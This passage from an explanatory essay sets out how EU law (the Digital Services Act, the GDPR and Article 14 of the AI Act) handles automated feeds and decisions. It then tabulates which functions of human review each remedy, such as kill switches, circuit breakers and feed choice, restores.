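### What EU law requires

European law has different remedies for feeds than for other automated decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess at least once a year whether their design and algorithms create serious risks, for example to elections, public health or children. They must reduce those risks, which can mean changing the recommender system, and pay for an independent audit every year. They must also offer at least one version of the feed that doesn't rely on a profile of the user. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

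This resembles the institutional oversight that Green proposed, because it covers the whole system instead of adding a person to each decision. But the platform does the first assessment itself, and the law doesn't define what counts as enough. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the act through addictive features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. The act does require platforms to involve people in deciding a user's appeal against a decision such as the removal of a post.

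The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions made solely by software if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. A loan refusal can count, but the order of videos in a feed usually won't. The word "solely" gives firms a reason to add a reviewer who changes nothing, although regulators say a token reviewer isn't enough.

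Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them, and so that overseers remain aware of automation bias. The duty does not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it. For listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

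Ordinary social media feeds and trading algorithms are not on the high-risk list, so Article 14 will mostly not apply to the most heavily automated systems. Where it does apply, awareness of automation bias may not be enough. People in the annotation experiment corrected fewer mistakes when correcting them took more work, and a better design could change that more easily than a warning could.

### Which function each remedy restores

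People in the loop could refuse an action, slow the system down, and sometimes see that the objective was wrong. They could also make different mistakes from one another. The remedies mostly restore one or two of these functions.

| Remedy | What it restores | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | Refusal and delay | Misses errors, especially when the program is usually right |
| Pre-trade limits and kill switches | Refusal of extreme orders | Misses harm within the limits |
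| Circuit breakers and price bands | Delay | Traders may rush to sell first |
| Speed bumps and batch auctions | Delay between programs | Too short for a person to use |
| Forwarding limits | Delay | Slow true messages too |
| Prompts and AI labels | Some refusal, by the user | Easy to ignore |
| Ranking by stated preference or agreement | A better objective | May reduce engagement |
| A choice of feeds | Some variety | Few users change the default |

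Automatic limits are the best replacement for a person when someone can define the mistake in advance, as with an order for $444 billion. They work poorly where the check depends on taste or local knowledge, which a reviewer can still supply if there are few enough items to read.

Variety gets the least attention. A circuit breaker stops every trader at the same price, and a ranking formula that promotes agreement applies to every user, so a flaw in either affects everyone at once. Regulators could ask large trading firms how their programs would respond to the same falling market and look for cases in which all the programs would sell. A firm can't do this alone because it doesn't know its competitors' trading rules.
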